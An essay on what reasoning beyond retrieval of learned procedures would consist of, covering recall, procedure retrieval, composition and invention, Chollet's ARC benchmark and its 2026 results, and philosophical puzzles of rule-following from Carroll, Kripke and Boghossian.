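# What Reasoning Beyond the Retrieval of Learned Procedures Would Consist Of

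## Recalling an answer, retrieving a procedure, composing procedures, inventing one

Reasoning, in the everyday sense, means drawing conclusions from what one already knows. The word became contested in artificial intelligence in the 2020s, because language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues) began to solve problems in mathematics and programming that people solve by reasoning. Part of the dispute over whether the models reason too is about what the word means. In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Højer (2025) reviewed the definitions that researchers in the field use and found them too loose to settle the dispute. For instance, a 2023 survey by Huang and Chang counts both systematic rule-following and a less structured reliance on intuition and experience as reasoning.

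Much competent problem solving relies on both memory and generalizable computation. Pupils memorize the school method for linear equations, for example, and it works on infinitely many equations. Researchers often treat the two as alternatives, asking whether models work through "generalizable computation or retrieval of memorized patterns" (*Beyond Fixed Directions*, 2026). Four categories describe problem solving better than these two: recalling an answer, retrieving a procedure, composing procedures, and inventing one.

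### Four ways to the same answer

Someone who solved 3x + 5 = 2 yesterday may simply remember that x = −1. This is recall, which means producing a stored answer to the exact problem posed. The remembered answer doesn't help with 3x + 5 = 8.

Most people who have taken algebra will instead recognise an equation of the form ax + b = c and use the method they learned for that form, which is to subtract b and then divide by a. Here 2 − 5 is −3, and −3 divided by 3 is −1. A procedure is a method like this that gives the right answer for a whole class of problems, in this case every equation of the form in which a is not zero. Retrieving a procedure means recognising the type of a problem and running the stored method on its particulars.

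In AI, "retrieval" can also mean looking things up in a collection of documents. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) describes *Reasoning Memory*, a system that looks up written procedures while a model is working on a problem. It improved results by 19.5% on average over the same models without the lookup. Retrieving a procedure, as meant here, happens in the solver's head or in the network and needs no such collection.

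Composition means combining known procedures in a way the solver has not seen before. For example, a solver might know the method for one unknown and know substitution, which replaces a letter with an expression equal to it, but never have seen anyone use the two together. Given the equations 2x + 3y = 12 and x − y = 1, the solver can rewrite the second as x = y + 1 and substitute that into the first to get 2(y + 1) + 3y = 12, which simplifies to 5y + 2 = 12. The old method now applies, and subtracting 2 and dividing by 5 gives y = 2, hence x = 3. Every step was familiar, but the solver had to notice that substitution would produce an equation the old method could solve.

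Finally, a solver invents a procedure when it arrives at one that it did not have and can reuse afterwards. For example, a solver might be able to add, subtract, multiply and divide, including with negative numbers, but know no algebra. These four operations are its primitives, the things it can do without breaking them into smaller steps. It might read 3x + 5 = 2 as saying that multiplying some number by 3 and then adding 5 gives 2. It can find the number by undoing those steps in reverse order, subtracting 5 and then dividing by 3, but it has to discover that order. Dividing first and then subtracting gives −13/3, which is wrong because three times that plus 5 is −8. A solver that sees why the reversed order works has a method for every equation of this form.

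The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. "Undo the operations in reverse order" is an arrangement of subtraction and division, so it looks like composition. Anyone who solves the pair of equations by composition and remembers how now has a method for such pairs, which looks like invention. The definitions do not settle whether invention is anything more than composition that the solver remembers, and much of the disagreement about reasoning depends on that question.

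### New to whom?

Which of the four labels applies depends on the solver's repertoire, the answers and procedures it had before meeting the problem. The same written solution can therefore get different labels for different solvers. The lines "3x = −3, x = −1" may be recall for a pupil who has memorized the worked example, retrieval for the pupil's teacher, and invention for a bright eight-year-old.

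Researchers in mathematics education have worked with this relativity for decades. Lithner (2012), in *Learning Mathematics by Creative or Imitative Reasoning*, distinguishes memorized reasoning (remembering the answer and writing it down) from algorithmic reasoning (remembering a method and applying it to the data). He contrasts both with creative reasoning, in which the sequence of steps is new to the person taking them, though not necessarily to anyone else, and the person can support it with arguments based on the mathematics involved. For example, working out how many outfits one can make from 3 pairs of trousers and 4 shirts may be a real problem for a child in grade 3 but is routine for a pupil in grade 7. If the younger child solves a few of these and realises that one just multiplies, or if the teacher explains it, all tasks of the type become routine for that child too. Lithner's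 creative category includes both composing and inventing procedures, and also re-creating a method that one once knew and has forgotten.

*The Real Story Behind Story Problems* (Koedinger and Nathan, 2004) offers the nearest thing to evidence on whether people find the "undo" method for themselves. The researchers gave short tests to 76 and then 171 students at urban American high schools. One problem asked for the hourly wage of a waiter who multiplies that wage by 6 hours, adds $66.00 in tips and finds that he has earned $81.90. The problem has the form ax + b = c. On stories of this kind, the students worked backwards through the operations 50% of the time, a strategy the researchers call "unwind" and say pupils do not typically get from classroom instruction. They translated the story into algebra and solved it symbolically only 5% of the time. When the same relation came as a bare equation,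 they unwound in 13% of cases and wrote nothing in 32%.

This does not show that any of the students invented unwinding. All of them had already had algebra lessons, and they could have picked up the method from earlier arithmetic, from a parent or from one another. The study does show that whether somebody "has" a procedure depends partly on how the problem is worded. The same students were given both versions, and many of them used unwinding on the story problem but rarely on the equation.

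The tests also revealed a strategy that is hard to place among the four levels. One student, looking for the number that gives 2.81 when multiplied by 0.37 and increased by 0.22, apparently tried 2, then 5, then 7, which works. Guessing and checking is itself an extremely general procedure. A solver can use it to reach a correct answer without recalling that answer, using a method specific to that type of problem, or having such a method afterwards.

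### How a language model comes by its repertoire

A teacher knows roughly which procedures a child has learned, but it is much harder to tell which ones a language model has learned, because of how developers build it.

Developers begin with pretraining, which runs the model on an enormous body of existing text and, for each token (a word or piece of a word), adjusts the model's internal numbers to give a higher probability to the token that came next. As Højer points out, this objective rewards matching the text and does not itself enforce logical consistency. The text includes worked solutions of linear equations, which the model learns to continue. In supervised fine-tuning, the developers then train the model to imitate chosen examples, which for problem solving consist of a question, an expert's written reasoning and the answer.

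In reinforcement learning (RL), by contrast, the model produces its own attempts, something scores them, and training makes the successful kind more probable. The scorer may be a second model that has learned human preferences, or a program that compares the answer with the known one or runs a test. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, uses this difference to distinguish the second approach from preference tuning. When a program does the scoring, according to *Native Reasoning Models* (2026), training reinforces any line of reasoning that ends in a correct answer, without checking the reasoning itself. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives an ordinary example of the whole sequence. Two versions of the language model Mellum 2 were fine-tuned, one of them for longer "thinking", and both were then trained with RL on tasks whose answers a program could check.

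The difference between these stages matters a good deal for the four levels because pretraining and fine-tuning use text that already exists, so the procedures the model learns from them are mostly ones that somebody wrote down. RL trains the model on text it generated itself, which could include a method that no one has written down. But RL can only reward attempts the model makes, so it can't reward a method the model never tries.

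A model's internal numbers usually stay fixed after training. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) notes that many current systems learn only in training or from the text in front of them. This complicates the definition of invention. The child who works out "undo in reverse order" normally still remembers it the next day, but a model might work it out during one conversation, use it on ten more equations there, and have no trace of it in the next conversation.

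A model often applies its repertoire of procedures in writing. A chain of thought is the intermediate text a language model writes before its answer, for instance "3x = −3" on the way to "x = −1". The technique dates from 2022, when researchers found that models did better on simple logic and mathematics if the prompt contained written-out reasoning or just a request to think step by step. Starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers trained models to produce a chain of thought without being asked, as Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* recounts.

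This should help for a structural reason. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that a single pass through the network performs a fixed number of layers of computation, however hard the problem is. Writing text lifts that limit because the model can read back what it has written and continue from there for as many steps as the problem takes. Whether the text also faithfully describes what happened inside the network is a separate question, and many researchers doubt that it does.

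A model's output involves chance, so one attempt at a problem may fail where another succeeds. Researchers therefore report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) used it in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* to test Codex, an early programming model, on 164 hand-written problems with an average of 7.7 automatic tests each. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred.

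To estimate the figure for a single problem they drew n attempts, with n at least as large as k, counted the c correct ones, and computed

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn from the pile are all wrong. They then averaged over the problems. Say that 10 attempts out of 200 are right. Then pass@1 is 5%, while pass@100 comes out above 99.9%.

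Pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves a problem, while pass@k for large k comes closer to measuring whether the model can solve it at all. This makes pass@k a possible gauge of the model's repertoire, but it assumes that someone can pick out the one good attempt, and it also counts lucky guesses. On a multiple-choice question with four options, blind guessing gets a pass@10 of about 94%, whereas a guessed program is much less likely to pass all its tests.

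### Why it matters which one it was

How a solver reaches a right answer matters when the problems are of a new kind, because there is no track record to rely on. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI argues in Quanta Magazine that it is more productive to discuss what the models can do than to qualify each success with a theory of its cause. That seems fair for kinds of problems on which people have already tried a model many times, since the track record is what one needs.

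Forecasts about AI depend largely on how well it will handle problems for which it has learned no procedure. A solver confined to retrieval should do well wherever its training supplied a procedure and badly elsewhere, however simple the problem. A solver that composes can also handle problems that yield to a combination of procedures it knows, and one that invents is not limited to those procedures. François Chollet, the software engineer who gave the example of ax + b = c, argues in *Future of AI*, a chapter of *Deep Learning with Python*, that larger models of the present type will not learn to cope with novelty by themselves. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 experts for a March 2025 report, and 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence, according to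 *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The figure covers only what respondents expected of the approaches of early 2025 and does not show their reasons.

The other reason concerns how to interpret test scores. Lithner remarks that one can fairly easily teach seven-year-olds to differentiate simple polynomials, which would earn them some points in an upper secondary examination, although they would have no idea what a function is. Examiners set the question to test knowledge of calculus, but these children's correct answers would show only that they had been drilled in a rule.

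Language models raise the same problem on a larger scale. Nwadike and colleagues ask the reader to imagine one model that has seen 3 mathematics questions of a certain style and another that has seen 10,000. The first may have to do real work to solve its next question, while the second may rely on something like muscle memory. If the training text contained the test question itself, or a near copy, the model can simply recall the answer. A benchmark score therefore measures success on the benchmark. What else it indicates depends on what the model had already learned, which outsiders can seldom inspect.

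### Seven views and four questions

Where, then, does reasoning begin? Seven answers are in circulation, and they do not all accept the question.

- Reasoning means building a new program for the problem at hand, and running a stored one is a form of memory.
- Every reasoner runs on rules it did not reason its way to, so the fact that a solver learned its methods cannot count against it.
- Reasoning is the composition of known procedures, and a solver need not create its parts from nothing.
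- There is no boundary, only a greater or smaller distance between the problem and what the solver learned.
- The boundary lies between answers that come straight out of a learned mapping and answers that the solver finds by generating and testing candidates on the spot.
- Reasoning divides as creativity does, into combining familiar ideas, exploring a space of possibilities under given rules, and changing the rules.
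- To invent a procedure is to add a reusable piece to one's library, so that solutions which used to be long become short.

Some of these views differ mainly in terminology. Others differ on what solvers can do, and evidence can help resolve those disagreements. Can training give a language model a new procedure, or does it only make the model use the procedures it already had more readily? Can anyone tell from the training data or the workings of the network how a model produced a given answer? Does the mathematics that AI systems have produced contain new methods, or old methods applied to new problems? Which of the distinctions can be tested in a way that would require one side to change its position?

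## The view that reasoning means building new programs

Chollet thinks people use the word "reasoning" for two different abilities. The first is storing program templates and fetching the right one for a familiar task. He uses "program" to mean any rule that turns inputs into outputs, which includes every procedure. The second is building a program for a task the solver has never seen, using parts it already has, such as working out the method for ax + b = c from the four operations of arithmetic. He thinks nearly every test rewards the first ability, which he considers less valuable.

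Chollet ranks them this way because he sees little difference between the first ability, retrieving a template, and plain memory. A pupil who has memorized the method and one who has memorized a few answers both look up a stored item that fits the question, and neither could answer if nothing fitted. Because Chollet lets the new program consist of old parts, he counts both composition and invention as reasoning proper, but not retrieval.

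In *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (Knoop and Chollet, 2024), Chollet describes a language model as a database of small programs, with the prompt as the query. (He and Mike Knoop run the ARC Prize, a nonprofit competition.) With unlimited memory, the database could be a plain lookup table. Because a real model's memory is limited, it has to express new programs using pieces of old ones, and this compression makes it generalize a little. But he compares the result to an existing road network, which can't reach new places, and intelligence to a company that can build roads to them.

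His evidence was a set of failures on easy problems. Models of the time could decode a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places, but only for the shifts that are common in online examples. They could also work out that if Alice has M sisters, her brother has M + 1, but only for ordinary values of M. A solver with the general rule would find all the values about equally easy. Chollet concluded that performance depended purely on how familiar a task was, and that this was a limitation of all deep learning. He made an exception for language models inside a larger program that searches through candidate solutions.

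### Intelligence as efficiency

Chollet gave the formal version earlier, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), where he defines skill as how well a system performs a given task. Skill is weak evidence of intelligence because a developer can produce it by building the solution into the system or by supplying enormous amounts of training data. He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its priors, its experience and the generalization difficulty of the tasks.

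Priors are whatever the system has at the start that already helps with the task. Experience is the useful information it takes in while practising. Generalization difficulty is the part of the solution that the practice material leaves open, and Chollet measures it in lengths of programs. Let S be the shortest program that solves the task to the required standard, and T the shortest program that does perfectly on the practice examples. H(S) is the length of S, and H(S | T) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when T is already available. Then

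generalization difficulty = H(S | T) / H(S).

Suppose the practice examples all have the form x + b = c. The shortest program that fits them is "subtract b". If the test includes equations of the form ax + b = c, where a is not always 1, the solver still lacks the step "divide by a", and the difficulty is perhaps a half. If the practice examples already vary a, the program that fits them also solves the test, and the difficulty is about zero, however large or awkward the numbers are.

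Leaving out some weights (for the value of each task and the probability of each course of training), the intelligence of a system is the average over tasks of

generalization difficulty / (priors + experience).

Two systems can thus be equally good at solving equations and still differ greatly in intelligence, if one needed ten examples to learn and the other needed ten million. Nobody can calculate this measure of intelligence for a person or a language model, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program for a task. As a practical substitute, Chollet created the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a test that gives every solver only a few examples of each task.

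### Approximate retrieval

Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies automated planning at Arizona State University, reached a similar conclusion about language models by a different argument. Unlike a database, which returns exactly what was stored, a language model rebuilds a likely continuation word by word, so its output resembles the stored material but need not match it. Kambhampati calls this approximate retrieval. It can produce a good plan or a plausible plan that fails, and asking the model which it is doesn't help much, because its answer also comes from approximate retrieval.

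He and his colleagues tested this on Blocksworld, an exercise in stacking blocks in a required order, moving one at a time. GPT-4 solved about a third of the problems. When they replaced the names of the objects and actions with unrelated words but kept the logic the same, it solved almost none. This change makes no difference to an ordinary planning program. *Can Large Language Models Reason?*, an early survey of the dispute by the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, describes a similar result from Wu and colleagues, who had GPT-4 work out what short programs would print in an imaginary version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. GPT-4 was much less accurate than with real Python.

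Kambhampati's remedy is to have the model propose plans and a separate program check them. The checker sends any errors back to the model until a plan passes, and the guarantee that the plan works comes entirely from the checker.

### The test Chollet chose

An ARC task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule, which differs from task to task, to a new grid. According to Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), the grids have at most 30 by 30 cells and ten colours, there are usually two to six demonstration pairs, and a typical rule is to move objects as if gravity pulled them. ARC limits priors by assuming only things that people pick up in childhood, such as counting and simple geometry, and it limits experience by giving only a few demonstrations.

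ARC-AGI-2, released in early 2025, keeps the format but has more complex tasks. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover what the moves do and what the goal is by acting. Its score compares the number of actions a player takes with the number humans needed.

Machines did badly on the first version for years. GPT-3 scored 0%, and the 2020 competition winner got 19% with a brute-force search through programs and no language model. Knoop and Chollet reported that OpenAI's o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached 21% by October 2024. Ryan Greenblatt got 43% by having GPT-4o write 2,048 candidate programs per task and running each on the demonstrations. This result fit Chollet's exception, since the same kind of model did much better inside a search loop.

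Then OpenAI's o3 scored about 76% in December 2024, and 87% with more computation. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, quoted Chollet's warning that o3 still failed some very easy tasks and might score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2. The lower-compute version scored about 4% on ARC-AGI-2 in partial testing. A year later, the best entry in the ARC-AGI-2 competition, which limits computing power, scored 24%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

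In the table below, figures from July 2026 onwards come from ARC Prize's *Results*, except GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores, which come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | o1-preview | 21% | — | — |
| From December 2024 | o3 | 76% to 87% | 4% | — |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
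| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |

The rise on ARC-AGI-3 took only months. In spring 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* had reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

### One model, two scores

Astra has two scores on ARC-AGI-3 because ARC Prize ran it with two harnesses. A harness is the software that gives the model the state of the game, passes its moves back, and controls how much of the earlier play remains available to it. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories into summaries. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness, at a cost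 of about $26,000, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, at a cost of about $19,000.

OpenAI had complained about this in July. Its staff found that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. They also found that the harness dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and summarizing the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the same measure.

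Memory seems to account for most of Astra's gap as well. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", far above its score at maximum effort in the Standard harness. TNW also warns against setting Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, as many news stories did, because the lower figure came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%.

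The higher figure seems fairer for judging whether a model can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game, since human players remember their thoughts from one move to the next. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with the Standard harness, which also gives every company's model the same conditions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer.

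ARC Prize called Astra's results a major milestone but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. The games have fixed rules, definite goals and no element of chance. A perfect score doesn't show that a model can handle open-ended problems, where it would also have to decide what to aim for.

### What is left of the claim

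Chollet first responded to o3 by extending the database picture. He supposed that the model still fetched stored programs but now used its chain of thought to search for new combinations of them. This was a guess, as OpenAI had said little about how o3 worked. In January 2025, in a remark that Willison also recorded, he granted that a system that passes ARC-AGI-1 has some fluid intelligence (the ability to handle problems one has not prepared for) and does not rely on memorized skill alone, though the test is a poor measure of how much fluid intelligence the system has.

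How much of a retreat this was depends on how broad an exception he had made for models inside a search program. In Greenblatt's system, the search was outside the model, in code that a person had written. Nothing that ARC Prize describes in the Provider Adapter proposes or checks solutions, so if the exception covers only systems like Greenblatt's, Astra's score is strong evidence against his claim. If the exception also covers a model that tries out ideas in its own chain of thought, the score doesn't contradict the claim, but the claim then applies only to models that answer without writing anything first, and hardly anyone uses them that way on hard problems. The 96.7% score at no reasoning effort is some evidence against even this narrower claim, although the model could still learn from the results of its moves.

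More direct evidence than scores comes from ARC Prize's run of Astra in a further harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and execute code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a navigation program, then one with rules for combat and another that modelled the moving patrols, and it checked its predictions against what happened in the game. This fits Chollet's description of reasoning proper quite literally, including the use of existing parts, since the search algorithms are surely familiar ones. In PRO-LONG, though, the model and its tools achieved this together.

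A defender of the 2024 claim might reply that ARC tasks are no longer new to the models. The public tasks are on the internet, and *ARC Prize 2025* acknowledges some risk that the semi-private ones have leaked, because testing commercial models means sending the tasks to the companies. Training on similar puzzles could help even without a leak. Cognizant trained a small network only on ARC material, and it solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks with two guesses each. A single model of the same kind scored only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2. Chollet would predict roughly this result for a system that has practised one kind of puzzle.

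Stored knowledge can greatly raise scores on ARC-AGI-3, according to a software company's own test. In Agno's *ARC-AGI Arcade*, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 37.33 on public games when it had no notes and 96.42 when it had notes made by another model. The second score is nearly perfect and depended heavily on retrieval. Astra's scores alone can't rule out that it had already met games like the semi-private ones, though Agno's test doesn't show that it had.

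In 2024, Chollet also expected a solution to combine deep learning with an explicit search over programs, and Knoop expected it to come from an outsider rather than a commercial laboratory training massive models. In November 2026, large commercial models are at the top of ARC Prize's table. Program search can still solve some tasks with little computation. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a system without any neural network that scores 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, using 30 seconds of processor time per task. Combined with the previous year's winning neural system, it reached 31.53% in the competition.

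The efficiency version of the view has held up better, because it never implied that a language model couldn't build a program. But ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on efficiency, and by its own measure they didn't. In the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Astra therefore makes better use of experience than people do if experience means actions in the game. People could easily be more efficient if Astra's experience includes everything in its training, but nobody knows how to calculate that. Chollet was among the early reviewers of the ARC Prize post on Astra, which describes "meaningful progress towards generalization" and doesn't revisit his claim about deep learning as a whole.

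Kambhampati has adjusted his view too. In 2024 his group found that o1-preview solved 97.8% of its standard Blocksworld problems and 52.8% of those with the names disguised, far more than earlier models. In *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (2025), he, Stechly and Valmeekam attribute such gains largely to training on answers that a program has checked, which builds some of the program's ability to check answers into the model. His case for an outside verifier doesn't depend on the models failing ARC, because a solver can check its own work on ARC tasks by trying a rule on the demonstrations or making a move and seeing what happens. Many real plans can't be tested this way before it is too late to change them.

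It is unclear whether retrieving programs and building them differ in kind. Chollet says there is a spectrum between the two, and the 2019 formula contains no threshold at which reasoning begins. He also grants that a language model can blend its stored programs, which lets it handle problems similar to those the programs already solve. The best argument for a difference in kind is that blending only works when a useful program lies between the stored ones. A rule that adds 4 lies between rules that add 3 and 5, but a solver has to choose between "subtract, then divide" and "divide, then subtract" because there is no useful midpoint.

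This difference between mechanisms is real, but it doesn't fully establish Chollet's conclusion. A solver that regularly finds the right order has some method for finding it, which it got from training, schooling or evolution. If running a stored method for equations is memorization one level up, then running a stored method for building methods looks like memorization two levels up. Chollet can correctly answer that a method for building methods reaches problems that a method for equations doesn't, but a pupil who learned the method for equations can also solve problems that a pupil who memorized the answers can't.

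## The view that every reasoner runs on rules it did not reason its way to

The objection that building methods already takes a method applies beyond Chollet's work. In 1895, the logician Lewis Carroll published an argument in the philosophy journal *Mind* which suggests that the objection holds for any solver. He wrote it as a conversation between Achilles and a Tortoise.

### Achilles and the Tortoise

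The two of them discuss a step from Euclid:

- A: Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and he challenges Achilles to force him to accept Z by logic. Achilles asks him to grant one more statement, C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C but still doesn't accept Z. Achilles protests that Z follows from A, B and C, so the Tortoise lets him add that claim as D. This can go on forever, with the Tortoise accepting each new statement but never Z.

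Achilles needs the Tortoise to infer Z, but he keeps writing that inference down as another premise. C describes the step from A and B to Z, and the Tortoise can accept that description without taking the step. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle made this point in 1946: "Rules, like birds, must live before they can be stuffed." A reasoner can consult some rules but has to act on others without consulting them.

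A written algebra rule also needs something to apply it. Suppose a pupil has a card with the rule "for ax + b = c, subtract b, then divide by a". To use it on 3x + 5 = 2, she has to see that a is 3 and b is 5, and then carry out the steps. A second card could explain how to match letters with numbers, but she would have to apply that card too. Similarly, when a user types the rule into a language model's prompt, something in the network still has to apply it to get from 3x + 5 = 2 to 3x = −3.

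In *Rules and Self-Citation*, Simchen (2023) discusses an attempt to stop the regress by having Achilles offer a premise that mentions itself, C′: if A, B and C′ are true, Z must be true. A Tortoise who accepts A, B and C′ but denies that Z follows from them is contradicting C′. (Conditionals that mention themselves can be used to prove anything, so Simchen also gives a safer version with two premises that cite each other.) Simchen rejects the objection that the Tortoise might accept C′ as a true statement but not as a guide to action. He thinks this distinction is empty, because accepting that a licence is in force is the same as treating the behaviour as licensed. He may be right, but this shows only that the Tortoise is inconsistent. As Simchen grants, the Tortoise could still fail or refuse to draw the conclusion, and adding another premise would not make him draw it.

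### Plus and quus

Carroll's puzzle is about how anyone gets from a rule to an action, and Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a related puzzle about which rule a person is following. If people needed an interpretation to follow a rule, that interpretation would itself be words open to several interpretations. *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026) summarises the difficulty by saying that if following a rule were only a matter of interpreting it, any action would agree with the rule on some interpretation. Wittgenstein looked instead to training, custom and agreement to account for how people follow rules.

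Saul Kripke gave the puzzle its best-known form in 1982, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets it out in detail. Suppose that you have never added a number as large as 57. You now work out 68 + 57 and get 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both smaller than 57;
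x quus y = 5, otherwise.

Every sum you have ever done fits both addition and quus. If you meant quus by "plus" and want to keep using the word the same way, you should answer 5.

Kripke agrees that the suggestion is crazy, but he asks what fact about you makes it false. Your past answers don't make it false, and the sceptic grants that you remember them perfectly. If you reply that you learned a general method, such as counting out two heaps and then counting them together, the sceptic can ask the same question about "count", because you have only ever counted heaps of limited size.

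A more promising reply is that you are disposed to answer 125. Kripke has two objections. First, people are finite, so some numbers are too large for you to have any disposition to add them, and the sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for those numbers. Second, a disposition determines what you will say, not what you should say. Someone who regularly forgets to carry is disposed to give wrong answers, and they are wrong because she means plus. Kripke also rejects the suggestions that addition is the simpler hypothesis, that you have a special experience of meaning it, and that you are a machine whose operations embody it. In the solution he offers on Wittgenstein's behalf, he gives up the search for a fact that settles which function you mean and turns to the practice of a community whose members check one another.

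Many philosophers think some reply to Kripke succeeds. But the mathematical point behind his argument, that any finite list of answers fits infinitely many functions, is much harder to dispute. So no matter how many sums a solver gets right, the answers alone can't show which procedure produced them.

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply this to language models in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*. A model learns from finitely many examples, and a test adds finitely many more, so success on the test doesn't establish that the model has acquired the rule. They report that models got nearly all additions right for numbers of the lengths used in training, but accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Six remedies from earlier research generally helped, and some let models handle considerably longer numbers, but with all six, accuracy still collapsed beyond some length.

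The collapse is good evidence that those models were not using the school method for addition, which goes column by column and works for any length. (A person doing very long sums also makes mistakes, but one would expect the mistakes to build up gradually.) The collapse isn't really an instance of Kripke's problem, though. Kripke's sceptic would have the same doubt about the models if they succeeded at every length anyone tried, and he would have it about the person marking the test too.

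So if finite training is to count against models and not people, the two must differ in some further way. Barman and colleagues suggest that a community goes on correcting a speaker, while a model under test faces only a fixed list of judgments. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) draws the stronger conclusion that a machine can match the patterns of arithmetic without following the rule of addition, because following a rule requires a place in a practice where others can evaluate, correct and justify what one does. This seems too quick, since developers correct models extensively during training and users correct them in conversation. Even if that correction falls short of membership in a practice, this would affect whether the model's answers count as following the rule, and we couldn't use it to predict which sums the model will get right.

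### Must a reasoner see that the conclusion follows?

If some rules simply operate, something must distinguish reasoning from any other process in which one belief causes another. Paul Boghossian's influential answer is the taking condition, which says that to infer something, a thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion because of that. Someone who remembers that it rained last night and knows that rain makes the streets wet infers that the streets are wet only if she takes those two thoughts to support that conclusion.

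Markus Valaris defends the taking condition in *What Reasoning Might Be* by comparing reasoning with reading faces. People judge one another's emotions from subtle cues that they often can't name. If you misread a face, your mistake is like an optical illusion, but if you draw a bad inference, others can fairly call you hasty or biased. The condition explains this difference, because a conclusion you infer reflects your own view of the evidence.

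The trouble is that "these premises support this conclusion" looks very much like Carroll's C. Wright (2013), in *Comment on Paul Boghossian, "What is inference"*, derives the regress from two assumptions:

1. All inference is a form of rule-following.
2. All rule-following involves an inference, from a state that contains the rule to what the rule requires here.

Together they imply that every inference needs another one before it. Making the earlier inferences unconscious doesn't help, since a brain can't carry out infinitely many of those either.

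Wright then asks what the "taking" could contain. If it is general, such as "any step of this kind is fine", the thinker still has to infer that this step is of that kind. If it is about this step alone, a thinker who can make endlessly many inferences needs endlessly many such states, and she would seem to have to infer each one from something general.

Boghossian responded by treating rule-following as a basic, unanalysable mental capacity. This fits his earlier defence of "blind" reasoning, which held that a person may be justified in using a basic rule of logic without having an argument for it, since any such argument would probably use the rule. But calling the capacity basic does not explain how taking the premises to support the conclusion makes a person draw it.

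Wright proposes dropping the condition. Any workable account of inference has to allow some transition that the thinker makes properly without first registering that it is proper, and once we allow one such transition, it is hard to see why inference can't be another. On his replacement, the Simple Proposal, a thinker infers a conclusion when she accepts the premises, moves to accept the conclusion, and does so for the reason that she accepts the premises. He compares this with somebody who wants a beer, believes there is some in the fridge and heads for the kitchen. Her belief and desire are her reasons, whether or not she thinks of them as reasons, and a smart dog can act for reasons without having the concept of one. Wright admits he has no further account of what it is to act for one reason rather than another, so much of the difficulty remains.

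In *Against the Taking Condition*, McHugh and Way (2016) add other objections. One is that children and animals seem to reason, though they may lack any concept of support. Another is that a detective's inference from the fingerprints on the weapon to the butler's guilt is rational only if his belief that the fingerprints support that conclusion is rational. He would ordinarily reach that belief by another inference, from a general principle about fingerprints.

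The best argument for the taking condition is that it would be very odd to conclude from your horoscope that you will pass a test while judging that horoscopes are no evidence of anything. The condition explains this oddness as a contradiction between two beliefs about whether the horoscope supports the conclusion. McHugh and Way reply that such a person is irrational because she is going wrong by her own standards, even if her beliefs don't contradict each other. They add that it is just as odd to believe something while believing that there is no reason to believe it. But this doesn't show that every belief requires a further belief that there is a reason for it, because then anyone with one belief would need infinitely many.

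These objections count against requiring a reasoner to reflect, in every inference, on whether the premises support the conclusion. I find nothing in them that rules out such reflection.

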